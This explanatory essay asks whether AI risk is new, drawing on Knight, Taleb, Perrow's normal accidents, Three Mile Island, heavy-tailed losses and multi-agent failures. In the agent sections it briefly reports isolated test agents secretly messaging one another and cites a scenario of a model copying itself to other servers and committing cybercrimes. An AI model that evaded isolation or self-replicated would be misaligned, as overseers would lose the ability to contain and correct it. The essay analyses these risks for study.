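# Whether AI Poses a New Kind of Technological Risk

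## What would make a technological risk new

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several technologies whose failures can hurt people far from where something went wrong. Others include nuclear power stations, chemical works, electricity grids, airliners and financial markets, and each has a history of accidents, inquiries and new rules. People who study AI safety disagree about whether AI belongs in that history or needs a separate one. They disagree partly about facts, such as how AI systems fail and how quickly, but they may also mean different things by "a new kind of risk".

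Dangerous industries already have safeguards such as licences, inspections, backup systems, operator training, incident reports and insurance. Governments and companies can adapt these to AI if it fails in familiar ways, and the main task is then to apply them, which is still hard. If AI fails in unfamiliar ways, the same safeguards may do little and may falsely reassure people. But a country that treats an ordinary risk as unprecedented may needlessly give up a useful technology.

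### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach people who build AI, follows the engineer Nancy Leveson in defining a hazard as a state of a system that foreshadows a particular loss. For example, petrol vapour in a closed garage is a hazard that can lead to an accident, such as an explosion. Engineers who can identify a hazard can remove it, or arrange for the system to return to a normal state, without knowing what would have triggered the accident.

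In everyday speech, "risk" means the chance of a harm together with how bad the harm would be. The economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique.

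The difference between risk and uncertainty matters because risks can be grouped. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, and records show that one house in 500 burns each year. The owner of a particular house cannot tell whether it will burn. The insurer expects 20 fires, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 it will pay for between 11 and 29, which is a narrow enough range to set a premium. This works only if the records describe next year's houses as well as last year's and the fires are largely independent of one another, since a single blaze that spreads through a district could burn far more houses than the insurer expected. Under Knight's uncertainty, there is no such group of similar cases and no record of past ones.

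Knight hedged his distinction. He granted that even judgments about unusual situations show some regularity when grouped by a common feature, and that a person facing a single isolated decision may as well ignore the difference. He also added, almost in passing, a category for events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

People who write about "AI risk" nearly always use "risk" in its everyday sense, which covers both of Knight's categories, measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. An airline can count how often its customer-service model quotes the wrong refund, but there is no record of societies that built machines more capable than themselves from which to estimate the chance of a bad outcome.

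### Black swans

Knight's leftover category is close to what Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability with experience in finance, made famous as the black swan. Europeans believed that all swans were white, based on millions of sightings, until a single black swan in Australia proved them wrong. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb sets three criteria for such an event. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. Its effects are extreme. Afterwards, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable.

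The last criterion is easy to underrate. After a disaster, investigators find memos, ignored alarms and a tidy chain of causes, which make it very hard to believe that nobody could have known. If Taleb is right, a good explanation after the event is poor evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. Taleb adds in a footnote that the worst mistake readers make is to look for an "objective" black swan, the same for everyone. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. An AI catastrophe, too, could be called a black swan only in relation to particular people. The same accident could surprise a company's directors but not an engineer who had been warning about it for months.

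Taleb concludes that people should worry less about improving their predictions and more about surviving their errors. This advice is strongest where losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total and past averages mislead. He also writes of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami that "What you know cannot really hurt you", since people who expected the wave would have built a warning system and fewer would have lived on the coast. But that holds only if the knowledge reaches somebody who can act on it and does. The accident behind the other main theory in this field is a difficult case for his claim.

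### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) argued that some accidents arise from the structure of a complex, tightly coupled system and not from one faulty part. He thought the usual explanations, such as a bad valve or careless operators, overlooked this. He called these accidents "normal" because the possibility of them comes with the system, however rarely they happen.

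The theory rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not plan. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry Perrow wrote later, contrasts an assembly line with a chemical plant. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so trouble can spread along routes nobody was watching. A system is tightly coupled if one event follows another so fast or so rigidly that there is little chance to intervene. The steps have a fixed order, none can wait, and the only spare parts or alternative methods are those the designers provided in advance.

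A system can have either property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When part of it fails, people can understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a committee can reverse a bad decision. Perrow was concerned with systems that have both properties, and he counted nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft among them. In these systems, the interactions between parts confuse the operators, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to work out what is happening.

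### Three Mile Island, step by step

In this type of reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate loop of water boils and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, keeps the pressure in the reactor's own loop steady.

Shortly after four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. The probable trigger was a minor fault, a bad valve that had let water leak into the air lines that operated some other valves. This had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down. With less heat leaving the reactor's loop, the water in it warmed and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let the pressure out. Eight seconds in, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Up to this point, the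 plant had responded as its designers intended.

The fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay, about 6 percent of the earlier amount. Emergency pumps started, but no water got through for eight minutes because two valves on their lines were shut. Somebody may have forgotten to reopen them after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were shut.

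Meanwhile, the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, had stuck open. The light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open was off, and the operators reasonably took it to mean that the valve was shut. The reactor lost cooling water through the open valve for two hours and 22 minutes.

Pressure was now falling, as it would with a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, as it would with too much water. No gauge measured the level in the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The water was starting to boil, and steam bubbles were pushing it up into the pressurizer. High-pressure pumps had come on automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.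 More than a hundred alarms had gone off by then, without helping the operators. The top of the core came out of the water, and over half of the core melted before the staff regained control.

The accident released little radioactivity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, with no detectable effect on health. The extent of the damage to the core took longer to emerge. In 1981, Perrow still thought the core had been damaged but had not melted.

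### Why no single safeguard was enough

In the encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The other was in a newly installed safety device, apparently the indicator for the relief valve. The staff could easily have dealt with any one of the four on its own.

His 1981 article describes problems with the obvious remedies. Training did not help because the industry prepared operators for accidents with one main cause, while failures can combine in a nearly limitless number of ways. After the accident, experts revised the instructions to tell operators to keep the high-pressure pumps running, but within months this advice proved dangerous at another plant and the experts partly withdrew it. More safety equipment adds parts, which creates more possible interactions.

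There were some very good warnings before Three Mile Island. In 1977 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority named Michelson wrote a long memo describing almost exactly what later happened, including the operators' mistake with the pumps. The NRC had the memo 16 months before the accident, and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had it 11 months before. Also in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at a plant in Ohio and the operators there made the same mistake, but luckily the reactor was at about nine percent of capacity. Engineers at the manufacturer then spent more than a year trying to get a warning sent to other plants, but it didn't go out until after the accident.

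The accident was a black swan for the operators in the control room but not for Michelson, who had described its mechanism in writing and in detail. Perrow calls such accidents unforeseeable because nobody can tell in advance which warning will matter most (the NRC was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year). He is right about the warnings, but "unforeseeable" is the wrong word for an accident whose mechanism Michelson had foreseen.

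In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) more directly criticize Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. They accept his account of the two properties but reject his conclusion because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree that redundancy can backfire, as it did at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of metal fitted for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its coupling or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one. They can limit the damage without knowing the cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink.

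The two sides are closer than this suggests. Perrow recommends redesigning some systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, and says that most risky systems have moved that way over time. The two sides disagree mainly about whether owners will pay for such changes, since complexity and tight coupling usually make a system more efficient. Whether an accident is inevitable also depends on the total operating time considered. If a type of plant has an accident on average once in 10,000 years of operation, a single plant with a 40-year life is unlikely to have one, but 400 such plants will run for a combined 16,000 years and should expect one or two.

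Perrow's category is also narrower than readers might expect from its fame. He excludes the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, all of which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes.

### Agents and swarms

Most people have used AI as a chatbot, which replies to their messages with text and leaves them to decide what to do next. An AI agent is a model that is given tools and a task, and takes a series of actions with little or no human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the usual tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes in its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the result and starts again, until it reaches the goal or uses up its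 budget.

When a flight is cancelled, a chatbot can explain the refund rules, while an agent can look up the booking, file the claim, check whether it went through and try something else if it did not. Much of the safety problem lies in what the agent tries after a failure. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that there is no standard definition of an agent. In the common design, however, the model chooses each action based on material that includes the output of earlier tools, so an error at one step can affect all the later ones.

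A model that behaves well in conversation does not reliably behave well as an agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they run as agents than when they run as chatbots. Developers therefore have to consider an agent's instructions, tools and surroundings as well as the model.

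An agent can use another agent as a tool. A swarm is a large group of agents that exchange information and affect one another's actions. Companies build small teams of agents on purpose, but groups can also form without a plan. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep apart during security tests found ways to leave one another messages. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated, put the total at about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

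Whether Perrow's theory fits these agents is disputed. They appear to have his two properties, since they act on one another's output faster than a person can follow. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly points out that applying the theory to a particular deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions.

### Four senses of "new"

A risk can be new in its mechanism, when a technology fails in a way that earlier ones did not. Adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s are an example. A simple controller, such as a thermostat, follows a fixed rule, while an adaptive one keeps re-estimating a mathematical model of the machine it controls. Williams (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describes how these estimates could go wrong. During long calm periods, the incoming signal varied too little to determine the model's coefficients, and they drifted.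 After running well for a long time, the system would suddenly start to oscillate. The oscillation made the signal vary enough to correct the estimates, and the system settled down again, which puzzled operators. A thermostat cannot fail this way because it has no estimates that can drift.

How far people can foresee a harm is a separate matter. The parts that failed in the nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island were ordinary ones, such as valves that stuck or that people forgot to reopen. Yet according to *Accidents, Normal*, the designers had not thought that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings, or that the zirconium around the fuel might react with the water. People can also foresee a harm only in part, and some may foresee it when others do not, as Michelson's memo shows.

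A technological risk could also be new in its scale and in whether its harm can be reversed. The gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Its causes were ordinary bad management and bad design. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a disaster on that scale, because the wind, the warning time or the number of people living nearby was different. The deaths at Bhopal are also irreversible, whereas the owners of Three Mile Island lost a reactor and faced a clean-up that ran until 1993.

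Finally, a risk can be new because it needs a new kind of remedy. Everyone understood from the start that aeroplanes could collide, but better pilots and stronger aircraft were of limited help in a crowded sky. It helped to rearrange the traffic itself, with separate lanes and enough distance between aircraft to give controllers time to correct mistakes. In Perrow's terms, this loosened the coupling. The American response to Three Mile Island was more conventional, with better training and instruments, at least two resident inspectors for each plant, and an industry body to police the operators.

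A risk can be new in one of these senses but not in another, so a plain yes or no to "is AI risk new?" is not very informative. Bhopal was terrible in scale, but chemical engineers already knew the precautions it called for. Bursting was a new mechanism, and engineers reduced it with purpose-built safety measures. Only the last sense determines whether familiar safeguards will be enough. The other three give reasons to expect that they will or won't, and each reason needs its own argument.

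There are three competing views of AI risk. The first is that AI's worst harms will be events nobody foresaw, so safeguards designed around known dangers will miss them. The second is that networks of AI agents fail in ways that no single agent does. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) supports this view with a range of scenarios. The third is that AI accidents are ordinary technological accidents, and that existing safety methods can handle them if people use them.

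## The view that the worst harms from AI will be unforeseen

Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, makes a detailed case for this view in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. He borrows Taleb's term "black swan" to describe unexpected AI harms that strike society at large. His examples from outside AI are the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. For AI, he imagines farm-management software that causes large crop failures, a drug-discovery program that somebody uses to design chemical weapons, and an advisory system that gives a government wrong or partial information. He thinks lawmakers have given most of their attention to harms they already know about, such as lending programs that discriminate against some applicants.

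Each of these imagined disasters depends on the software, the people who chose to use it, the companies that sold it and the rules they worked under, so an inspector who examined only the software could miss the danger.

When Kolt wrote, the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. It sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they seemed, banning a few, such as social scoring, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and medical devices, and placing few requirements on the rest. Such a law depends on its list of uses, and the procedure for changing the list was slow.

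Kolt found three gaps in this approach. The draft dealt poorly with general-purpose systems, which people can put to almost any use. A provider could avoid the high-risk duties by writing in the instructions that customers should not use the system for high-risk purposes. The draft also barely addressed deliberate misuse, which it mentioned twice in 85 articles, and it exempted systems developed for scientific research. Finally, it treated AI as a product that might injure a consumer, so it offered little protection against damage to elections or public trust, where no single consumer is the victim. He thought the American proposals, most of them voluntary, had similar gaps.

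The EU has since closed part of the first gap. The final Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models. But it kept an exemption for research, and OpenAI's agents were in security tests when they began leaving one another messages in July 2026.

Decades ago, the technology scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty that better drafting can't remove. Early in a technology's life, governments could easily change its course but don't know what to change. By the time they know, the economy depends on the technology and change has become hard.

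### Why AI might produce more surprises

Collingridge's dilemma applies to every technology, so people who think AI is different need a further argument. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in his 2024 essay *Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear technology posed one major threat, nuclear war, which everyone could easily imagine. AI, he writes, creates "hundreds of threatening scenarios", many of them hard to imagine, such as new types of financial crisis or religious cults led by AI. He attributes this to AI's ability to make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. In a conversation published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2024), he said that an atom bomb, by contrast, could not decide whom to bomb.

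Harari's contrast between nuclear technology and AI fits bombs, but it overstates how foreseeable nuclear accidents are. The operators at Three Mile Island faced a combination of failures that their training had not covered. Harari was also evidently able to imagine the AI scenarios he lists. He is still partly right, because engineers trying to prevent an explosion can work backwards from it to everything that might cause it, whereas AI has no single loss to start from.

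The first of three more specific reasons to expect surprises is the range of uses. The maker of a kettle can list nearly everything people will do with it, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce English text and the model also learned to write computer code. Other companies build products on such models, so a defect can turn up in places the developer has never heard of. Kolt compares this to a 2017 breach in which one flaw in widely used software exposed the financial records of 143 million people.

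Harms from AI may also be hard to foresee because developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. A civil engineer calculates a bridge's strength before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers test a model after training it and can miss any ability they don't test for. Kolt describes a model that went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly, merely because its developers trained it for longer. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) points out that if a company has already published such a model for anyone to download, it has few ways to withdraw or repair it.

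People also change their habits when they get a new tool, and some look for ways to abuse it, whereas the water in a reactor behaves the same way whatever the operators hope for. Within a week of ChatGPT's release in 2022, the programming forum Stack Overflow had banned answers written with it, because users were posting large numbers of answers that looked right but were often wrong. To show how easily a drug-discovery program could be misused, researchers had it design 40,000 chemical warfare agents in six hours, though only on a computer. Kilian says the effects of recommendation algorithms on voting and on teenage suicide "were not on anyone's radar" until the algorithms had become fairly sophisticated. Researchers still dispute how large those effects are.

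These reasons reinforce one another, because each new ability gives users something new to try. Safety tests therefore go out of date quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and new weaknesses appear at a similar pace.

### How a heavy tail makes past losses misleading

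Several years of wide AI use with mostly small losses would be weak evidence of safety if the distribution of losses has a heavy tail, meaning that a few rare events cause much of the total harm.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. If the minimum loss is $1 million, the probability that a loss exceeds x million dollars is x^(−α), where α is the exponent. With an exponent of 1.1, about 8 percent of losses exceed $10 million and about 0.6 percent exceed $100 million. Each tenfold increase in size makes a loss about 12.6 times rarer, so the greater size of large losses almost makes up for their rarity. Losses between $10 million and $100 million add up to about four-fifths as much as those between $1 million and $10 million.

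The median loss, which half of all losses exceed, is 2^(1/1.1), or about $1.9 million. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 1.1/0.1, or $11 million. Only about 7 percent of losses are larger than the mean. In the long run, the largest 1 percent of losses account for about two-thirds of the money lost.

An insurer who knew only past losses would probably set the premium too low. The average of 100 past losses would typically be about $5 million, less than half the true mean. Even with 10,000 losses, it would typically be about $7 million. Roughly nine records in ten would understate the mean, because most contain too few of the rare, enormous losses. The insurer with 10,000 houses did much better because its fires were similar in cost and largely independent.

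The mean also depends heavily on the exponent, which is hard to estimate. If the exponent is 1.05 instead of 1.1, the mean rises from $11 million to $21 million, while the median stays at about $1.9 million. The two distributions would look nearly the same in a short record.

The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical insurance company for which rare fires are so costly that its expected profit is negative infinity. The company learns from each fire and fixes the cause. Within a few decades, it has eliminated 95 percent of fires, but its expected profit is still negative infinity because the ruinous fires have other causes. It has also lost most of its warnings, because the moderately large fires had kept people alert.

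That story depends on small and large fires having different causes. But the accident at Three Mile Island had largely the same causes as an earlier, nearly harmless one in Ohio, and a timely warning based on the Ohio accident could have prevented it. So whether AI developers can learn from minor incidents depends on whether minor and catastrophic incidents share causes, and the shape of the distribution cannot show whether they do.

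### Whether AI losses have a heavy tail

The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 incidents in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker as of June 2026. The tracker rates each incident's severity for ten kinds of harm. They calculated versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. A value near 0 means all incidents are about equally severe, and a value near 1 means a few account for nearly all the harm. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated.

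A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but so could other distributions. An index can be high simply because most incidents involve no environmental harm. The ratings are also ranks, not sums of money, so two disasters can both get the top rating even if one is a thousand times worse. The data therefore cannot show how far the tail extends.

Records for a single type of system can contain very few serious incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025 and classed 96 percent of them as negligible or minor. Only three counted as "substantial", which is far too few to estimate how likely extreme harms are. One of the three, in 2017, involved the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The severity-weighted total seemed to be rising, but the trend was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.078).

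Insurers, who have money at stake, are more worried. Trout and colleagues, who include people from several insurance companies, see signs that a growing share of AI incidents are extreme. The worst known cases involving the most advanced AI went from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits by 2025. The group also notes that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce many claims at once. The growing severity of the worst cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI use has grown enormously. With more use, the worst case tends to be more severe even if the share of extreme incidents stays the same, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

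Other researchers look at losses in related fields. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compares its assumed losses from AI agents with documented losses from software and cyber incidents, which range from small customer disputes to billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. It deliberately does not use them to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) measured losses from attacks on financial programs that run on blockchains, and found that fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80 percent of the total. The paper also reports that the data fit a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution. That is less certain, because the paper gives a p-value below 0.001 as support, and in the usual version of that test a low value counts against the fit. The concentration of losses doesn't depend on the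 test. The data also leave out more than $70 billion in larger failures, such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Automated systems have caused at least one sudden and very large loss. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) cites the Flash Crash of 2010. Trading programs reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, although prices mostly recovered the same day.

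Evidence from related fields and the fact that many users share a few models make it reasonable to assume that AI losses have a heavy tail, but nobody can yet estimate reliably how heavy it is. A short record without a catastrophe would be unsurprising whether the tail is light or heavy.

### Dangers people have discussed for decades

Critics of this view can point out that many people have long predicted an AI catastrophe. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity in 1863. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists him along with others such as the mathematicians Alan Turing, in 1950, and Norbert Wiener, in 1960. Some warnings have been much more specific. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025) gave as an example of a catastrophic accident a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several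 major cybercrimes. Seven months later, OpenAI had agents misbehave in security tests in a way that resembled this example, which makes the incident hard to call unforeseen.

The reply is that people can foresee an event in more or less detail. Butler foresaw a type of outcome, but a warning that machines may one day take over gives an engineer nothing specific to fix. The insurance paper described a kind of accident, but its one-sentence scenario didn't mention agents leaving one another messages. Michelson's memo about reactors described a mechanism that engineers could have acted on.

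Old warnings can even direct attention to the wrong risks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) says that for a century and a half people have worried almost entirely about how powerful machines might become. It argues that trouble will come from the organisations that build them, which can complete every safety procedure and still drift toward failure.

This reply works for some of Kolt's examples but not for others. People have worried about chemical weapons for more than a century, and the researchers with the drug-discovery program showed how AI could help to design them. Such a disaster would be foreseen but neglected. Kolt's account of the AI industry helps to explain the neglect. If a programming assistant writes insecure code, most of the harm falls on people who use the finished software and have never dealt with the assistant's developer. They may not be able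 to prove who was at fault, and each may lose too little to sue. The developer therefore has little reason to spend money on safety, even if it knows precisely what could go wrong.

Much of the case for regulation doesn't depend on the harms being unforeseen, so it is stronger than the black-swan label suggests. Better forecasting will do little about a danger that companies already know of and don't pay for.

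### Whether anyone can test the claim or act on it

The claim that something unforeseen will happen is nearly impossible to refute. A surprise disaster would seem to confirm it, and if no disaster comes, its supporters can say that one hasn't come yet. Regulators also can't use the claim to decide what to do next.

A more precise version of this view could be tested. Researchers could take a dated list of AI dangers, wait several years, and count how many serious incidents fall outside it. They could then do the same for chemicals or aviation. If the view is right, the share of serious incidents that fall outside the list should be larger for AI.

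The EU's draft law offers one informal test of this kind. The first version, which the European Commission published in April 2021 after years of expert discussion, did not mention general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to work out how to handle such systems while they were already negotiating the bill. This supports Kolt's claim that lists of known dangers go out of date, but it is a single case. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the drafters may have missed something others had already noticed.

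People can also prepare for a harm without knowing its cause. A hospital with spare beds can use them after an earthquake or during an epidemic. Kolt points out that public health and financial authorities plan for crises they cannot predict. He wants AI regulators to use varied safeguards that are unlikely to fail together.

People can act on this view by taking general precautions, such as keeping spare hospital beds, but that leaves open how much to spend. Spare beds cost money every year. If the mere possibility of a surprise were enough to justify them, it would justify any number of beds, and the same precautions for every new technology. To argue for special treatment of AI, supporters of the view need to show that its surprises are more likely or worse than those of other technologies.

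### Small harms that add up

The view also assumes that a catastrophe would be a sudden, extreme event. Several philosophers and risk researchers describe how one could instead develop slowly, as harms that people can already see add up.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could not recover. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically because a machine far more intelligent than people pursues a harmful goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could otherwise have survived triggers its collapse.

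She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered within about a month, but in this one, already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot, and countries busy with their own emergencies cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

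Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to be a catastrophe. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which he supports by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Constant cyberattacks use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 at its peak left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people can protect themselves and so have less reason to fix the problem, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

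Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world at the outset, that people can keep up with the pace of change, and that AI agents do not pursue unlimited goals. He deliberately focuses on harms and leaves aside the possibility that AI will strengthen cyber defence more than attack. He concludes that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, but does not estimate its probability.

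Kilian examines the forces behind such harms. He uses "structural risk" to mean the dangers that arise as AI and society change each other through incentives, shifts in power and chains of reaction. The cause may be social, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before it has finished testing, or technological, as when a recommendation algorithm changes what people believe. He worries most about cases where the two reinforce each other. For example, one country speeds up its military AI because it distrusts a rival, the rival does the same, and both become more distrustful. He compares structural risk to the history of fossil fuels, which powered factories and railways but also polluted the air and changed the climate over two centuries, damage that can't be traced to a single moment.

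The comparison also suggests that the process isn't unique to AI. Kilian writes that all general-purpose technologies, including electricity and the personal computer, have had indirect effects that spread this way.

Supporters of the unforeseen-harm view can reply that people can see individual harms without foreseeing their combined effect. Everyone in the 2040 story knows about the job losses and the false news, but the collapse still surprises them. The collapse also depends on a sudden trigger, something like a black swan, in addition to the gradual decline. Kasirzadeh wants a network of monitors to watch for dangerous thresholds, as financial regulators watch for trouble across the banking system. But she says researchers don't yet know which early warning signs would show that a threshold is near.

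The reply keeps the claim that a catastrophe would come as a surprise but gives up the claim that lists of known harms miss the danger, because on the accumulative account the known harms are the danger, or a large part of it. If minor harms wear down a society's ability to cope, reducing them makes a catastrophe less likely, even if nobody ever works out what would have triggered it. If catastrophes instead have separate causes, as in the story of the insurance company, a fall in minor incidents is weak evidence that one has become less likely.

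## The view that networks of AI agents fail in ways no single agent does

The second view is that the danger lies in how AI agents affect one another. Bales argues that social harms can make one another worse, and supporters of this view expect something similar among AI agents. They claim that interactions between agents can cause failures even when each agent works as designed. If they are right, a developer who tests agents one at a time will miss these emergent failures.

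### A $23 million book about flies

Two very simple programs can produce an emergent failure. In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen found the cause by watching the prices of both new copies rise, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

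Each seller evidently let a program set its price. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to always be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy elsewhere if somebody ordered it, so it charged more and relied on its good ratings to attract buyers.

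If bordeebook's price is P, profnath's next price is 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P. With one round a day, the price doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds raised bordeebook's price from about $2.2 million to $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

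Each program followed its own rule correctly. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's program would have settled just below that price and bordeebook's about 27 percent above it. An inspector testing each program this way would have approved both. Whether the prices rose or fell depended on the product of the two multipliers, which is a property of the pair. If bordeebook's multiplier had been 1.001, the product would have been slightly less than 1, and both prices would have drifted slowly towards zero.

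Eisen notes that neither program checked whether a price made sense. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the rise, so a small change to one part can fix an emergent failure. But someone testing the programs separately would have little reason to think of that change.

Some safety properties of individual agents carry over to a network of them. If no computer in a building has a connection to the outside, no combination of them can send a message out. Good behaviour doesn't carry over as simply, because a test shows how an agent behaves in the surroundings of the test, while in a network its surroundings include other agents that react to it.

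### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such failures in detail. It leaves out risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sorts the rest into three failure modes according to whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to move right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to move left, following Indian conventions. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters. Copies without this training failed only twice.

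The group uses "conflict" broadly, to mean any outcome among agents with different goals where another possible outcome would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. War usually qualifies, and so do much smaller failures. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but half empty, even though each assistant had done what its user wanted.

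AI agents collude when they cooperate where people want them to compete. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt programs that adjust prices using data on past prices, competitors and the weather. Margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with any competition, which strongly suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high. Nobody needs to have instructed them to do this, because a program can learn from experience that high prices are profitable.

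Better models should reduce miscoordination, since agents that can talk to one another can agree on a rule. The driving experiment used models that are now several years old, so it is weak evidence about current agents. Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. The petrol programs are more worrying than the driving experiment because they were much simpler than current agents and still raised prices.

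### Seven risk factors

The catalogue also lists seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, problems of commitment and trust, weaknesses in multi-agent security, selection pressures, network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency.

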